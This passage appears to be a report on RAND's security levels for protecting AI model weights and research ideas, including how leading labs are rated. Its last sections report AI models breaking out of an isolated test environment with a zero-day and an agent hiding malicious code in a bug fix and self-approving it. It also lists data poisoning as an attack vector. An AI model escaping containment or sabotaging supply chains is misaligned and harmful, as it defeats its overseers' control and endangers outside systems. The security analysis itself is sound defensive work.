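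The draft is more specific than anything in the company frameworks, but it applies only to SL5. Google DeepMind and Anthropic refer to levels between 2 and 4, and the draft does not settle what those should mean in practice. It also does not commit the companies whose staff contributed, since the draft states that an acknowledgement is not an endorsement.

### Levels for research ideas

RAND itself has extended the scale to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. In work published on 20 July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five "insight security levels", ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. These levels add to the ones for weights, and a company can choose a different level for each, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

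Know-how is harder to guard than a file because it is small and spread out. The weights can stay on a few servers, but an idea may exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. The transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, is simple enough that someone could have leaked it in a phone call. Output limits would not stop such leaks, since even RAND's example limit for SL3, 400 kilobytes an hour, would let out about 60 thousand-word descriptions in that time.

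Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors. Most come from the 2024 report, and six are new:

- drawing information out of employees in conversation
- former employees who take their knowledge elsewhere
- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside them
- reading over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets

The report's experts worried most about people, including employees who say too much at a conference or party without meaning harm. Several routes to the weights, such as exposed passwords and former staff, seemed feasible even for amateurs.

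The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2, information is shared informally with only the teams that need to know. ISL3 introduces formal compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements, and ISL4 separates them with encryption. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments or work remotely on protected ideas, and the measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. These rules would hurt research more than the equivalent rules for weights, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

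The evidence is thinner than for the earlier report on weights, which drew on 32 interviewees. Twenty experts took part, ten of them in person at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They disagreed about costly physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Most of those with an intelligence background thought these were essential for defending against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money.

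Unlike a stolen model, a stolen idea can't be run, and the thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use it. But a rival that has these can apply the idea to every later model. Research cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, largely because of better methods. For a state or company that already trains large models, the ideas could be more valuable than any one set of weights.

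### Why this scale spread

The reasons for the scale's success have to be inferred, but timing probably helped, because companies had just promised to manage severe risks and needed a way to describe their security. The scale also seems to have had little competition. Google DeepMind admits that RAND did not design the framework for the risks of automated AI research, but says it uses the levels anyway because they are "the most useful reference in this area".

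The numbers are easy to repeat, and an executive or legislator can understand that level 4 is stronger than level 3 without knowing anything about encryption. Defining the levels by attacker probably helped more. A company that worries about a dangerous capability already has to ask who would misuse it, and it can use RAND's attacker classes to convert the answer into a security level. Google DeepMind reasons this way about weapons and refers to OC3, one of RAND's attacker classes.

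Company security staff were also involved from early on. Both the 2024 report and the SL5 draft thank Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud. People who helped shape a framework are more likely to use its terms at work. Some of the agreement on the levels therefore comes from the same small circle of people, though the overlap doesn't prove that these three persuaded their employers to adopt them.

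The levels may also have caught on because citing them requires little of a company. It can adopt the goals, set aside the benchmarks and make the highest levels conditional on what its competitors do, all without changing how its researchers work. Fewer companies would probably have used the scale if it had required them to follow RAND's full lists from the start.

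## How do leading companies rate, and how far can the rating be trusted?

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with the matter as the source of the rating. Reuters said it could not verify the story. If the rating is right, the companies can keep out most criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government.

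Two former US officials spoke on the record. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security practices, said they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they need against a state as capable as China. Her statement is the best public support for the rating, though she may have used some of the same evidence as the reviewers. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on security does not match what they say about risk. Mehta (2026) quotes her in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* as saying they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

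Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, which is a good reason to doubt the rating's precision. Outsiders can't see how fast data can leave a server, how many people can copy the weights, or whether a second person really checks each change to sensitive code. They infer these things from documents and conversations, so they could overlook a strong defence or credit the company with one that doesn't work. But the objection doesn't address the main charge, that a capable state could steal the weights, and Anthropic had already conceded that in August.

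### Anthropic's account of its own security

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, includes an appendix on the security of model weights. The company's ASL-3 protections are designed to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Their scope excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together new zero-days. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers and that it is investing heavily in becoming able to do so.

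The exclusion of insiders dates from 14 May 2025, when Anthropic amended a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Until then the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. It still covered "basic insider risk", but defined this as the risk from people without even temporary access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 should also stop insiders who do have that access, such as a senior researcher. A company could therefore meet Anthropic's standard and still miss the SL3 goal, which fits a rating of "just below SL3".

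*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on LessWrong, argued that Anthropic probably fails to meet even its own standard. Someone replied that the May amendment had put the threat in question out of scope. The post's author disagreed and pointed to the policy's list of attackers that remain in scope, which includes corporate espionage teams and internal employees. Both sides were reading the same policy, so naming the attackers to be stopped did not settle which attacks counted.

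The August report also names ten security controls, which a security blog summarises in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026):

- limits on outgoing bandwidth
- approval by two people for access to the weights
- a list of approved programs, with all others blocked
- hardware security keys
- checks on which devices may connect
- restrictions on where cloud storage can be
- hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts
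- separation of the network into segments
- central monitoring for unusual activity
- rejection of privileged operations from unapproved locations

Several of these controls resemble measures in RAND's benchmarks for SL2 and SL3. Confidential computing, which RAND requires at SL4, is not on the list. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so readers can't judge how strong each control is. Under a bandwidth limit, for example, copying a terabyte could take two hours or three months.

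Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent, because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies and because models are improving faster than defences. It also expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to get its models' abilities through the paid service. A company that succeeds against distillation may therefore need better protection for its weights.

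### Outside estimates and a break-in at OpenAI

OpenAI's rating has less public evidence behind it, though outsiders have found weaknesses that could affect several companies. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report, then unreleased, that Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI co-wrote. The report found that attackers could steal models from today's top AI data centres or disable the sites for months with relatively cheap attacks. Sites still under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, were probably vulnerable too, according to the report. Harris warned of dozens of "stranded assets" that nobody could retrofit to the necessary standard. If he is right, some companies can't reach the highest levels by adding software and staff, and will have to move their most sensitive models to new buildings.

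Smaller developers may be less secure. The Washington Times (2024) quoted Harris as saying that security was "far lower" at companies without the scale of Google or Microsoft. That estimate is more than two years old, and the December ratings do not update it because they cover only two of the richest developers.

In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). The break-in is evidence about OpenAI's outer defences, but it doesn't prove that the researchers could have copied a model, because the weights should have further protection. Still, three people with a commercial AI model are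 much closer to RAND's OC2, a single professional working for several weeks, than to a state operation.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies have been recruiting from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. These recruits could help meet RAND's SL4 benchmark, which calls for at least ten people with direct experience of state-level hacking, but they would not make up for missing hardware or an unsuitable building.

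### What a rating can measure

RAND did not define "at or just below SL3" as a level. Its benchmarks are cumulative, so a company that lacks one SL3 measure is formally at SL2, even if it has several SL4 measures. Such a company may be much safer than one that has only just reached SL2. The phrase can therefore describe a company with no programme against insiders or one that lacks only a few staff or a second independent layer of defence.

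Reviewers could also reach different results depending on whether they use RAND's goals or its benchmarks. Because RAND gives no audit procedure, two careful reviewers could rate the same company a level apart. RAND accepts that assessing whether a company conforms to a level is difficult and can be controversial.

Another difficulty is that RAND wrote the levels for systems that hold weights, while the December ratings apply to whole companies, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out. A company may keep copies of its best model in its own research cluster and in several cloud providers' data centres. A thief needs only one copy, so the rating should reflect the least secure location rather than an average, which would hide the weakness.

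A reviewer who relies on a company's own list of risks could miss a weak point, as an incident at Anthropic's suppliers shows. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an access key. They used it to query models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the route within a day, and nobody accessed any weights. But its February risk report had not considered data collection platforms "as a risk surface", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

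Controls can also stop working without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for dangerous biological requests blocked nothing on those platforms, which about 50,000 people used. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the log of what the filters would have flagged. These filters don't protect weights, but a bandwidth limit or access rule could fail in the same way. An audit therefore has to test whether each control works, as well as whether it exists.

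### The experts' disagreements

Even a perfect audit would not show how much protection each level gives. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation, which gets a top state's full resources. OpenAI and Anthropic are almost as secure as they need to be if the first group is right, but if the second is right, even SL5 would not protect them from a state that made their weights a top priority. SL4 could still stop that state's more routine operations.

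The experts also argued about how many people a company can safely allow near the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 1% chance of being bribed, coerced or tricked into helping a thief over some period, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them helps is about 18% with 20 people and 63% with 100. This shows why some experts wanted very short lists, although these would keep many researchers from working with the weights directly. Requiring two people to approve each action would also lower the risk of theft. The dispute over output limits involves a similar trade-off between stopping thieves and serving customers.

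Some commenters in online forums make a more basic objection to the levels. They argue that no organisation is secure against a determined state, and that formal levels confuse enforcing a policy with being secure. The second point has some merit, because a company can show that everyone uses a security key and that two people sign each request, and still be breached by a route that no policy covers. RAND's benchmarks partly address this by requiring outside teams to attack the system and, at the higher levels, to attack each layer of defence separately. A company that adopts only the written rules omits these tests, which are the scale's best answer to the objection.

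Success can be defined as a probability of keeping the weights safe over a given period, instead of as perfect safety. A system with a 10% chance of losing its weights in a year has about a 27% chance of losing them within three years. Cutting the yearly chance to 2% lowers the three-year figure to about 6%. Neither system is "state-proof", but the second is much better, and the remaining risk may be acceptable for a model that will be out of date in a year. RAND's phrase "can likely thwart" is close to this definition, but it gives no percentage or period. Adding both would make a rating more useful, although the evidence for any particular number would be weak.

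### What better security costs

Rosen said that better security would require companies to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict what employees can access. She acknowledged that this could slow work on new models. Companies that delay such measures often argue that a slower pace would let China catch up. Harris told the Washington Times that this argument is "an illusion". His point is strongest when a rival can steal the resulting model, because the rival then also gets any advance the company made by moving faster.

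Suppose strict security slows a company by 10% for a year, delaying it by about five weeks, and its lead over the next-best developer is six months. If a theft would wipe out that whole lead, the measures are worth the delay on competitive grounds once they cut the chance of theft by about 20 percentage points. A company with a two-month lead has less to lose, so the measures would have to cut the chance by about 60 points. This rough calculation leaves out harm from misuse, most of which falls on the public, so a company that weighs only its own interests will tend to spend too little on security.

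That is the best argument for Neuberger's view that the government should require more. If every American developer had to follow the same rules, none would lose ground to a domestic competitor by obeying them, though they might all lose ground to foreign ones. Rosen also wanted the government to help by sharing specialist expertise and classified threat assessments. Companies need that help to aim their defences well, because much of what governments know about the strongest attackers is secret.

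### Do the scores from 2024 still hold?

RAND warned that the feasibility of attacks could change, and AI has since become much better at hacking. Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude against more than 30 organisations in 2025, with AI agents carrying out up to 90% of the attack on their own, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*. If AI does 90% of the work, one person can in principle do the work of ten, which is the difference in headcount between OC2 and OC3. But a lone criminal would still lack an OC3 group's infrastructure, and these hackers already had a state's backing, so the headcount comparison exaggerates the change.

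Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 several OpenAI models used a zero-day to break out of an isolated test environment and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with the models' safeguards off and internet access on. In ten runs, models took action against real targets. In the most serious case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, then used a second account to approve the change. The agent had chosen the wrong project, but its method was a supply chain attack, one of RAND's nine categories.

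Tests before the release of Claude Mythos 5 found a meaningful leap in offensive hacking ability, according to the security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. A model can be dangerous even if it only exploits known flaws. SL1 usually allows two weeks to install an update, so attackers who can turn a published fix into a working attack within hours have most of that time to attack systems that haven't been updated.

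If AI makes weaker attackers more capable, RAND's rule for assigning defences to levels would require some defences at lower levels. In 2024 the experts gave amateurs at most a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a zero-day, so defences against this attack start at SL2. If AI has raised amateurs' chances above 20%, those defences should start at SL1. Defences against attackers with direct access to many zero-days would similarly move from SL3 to SL2 if lone professionals could now get that access. Nobody has published new scores, so it is unclear how many of the 38 attack vectors now call for defences at a lower level.

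The change would affect the benchmarks more than the goals. SL3 would still mean stopping a criminal gang, but the gang could do more with its money than in 2024, so a company could have every measure RAND listed for SL3 and still fall short of that level.

Some defences should hold up better than others against attacks that use AI. AI is little help in an armed break-in, and a physical limit on outgoing data slows a skilled attacker as much as an unskilled one. Defences that depend on software having few undiscovered flaws are more exposed, including the kind of isolation that OpenAI's models escaped. This strengthens RAND's case for building the most critical protections into hardware.

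Defenders have AI too, and Anthropic first gave its Mythos models to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software before attackers had similar tools. Of the misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that Anthropic described in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), only one, a case of distillation, involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. That is mildly reassuring, but it covers only misuse that Anthropic detected on its own service. According to OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*, Chinese models have already matched Mythos in some cybersecurity scenarios, so attackers may not need Anthropic's service for long.
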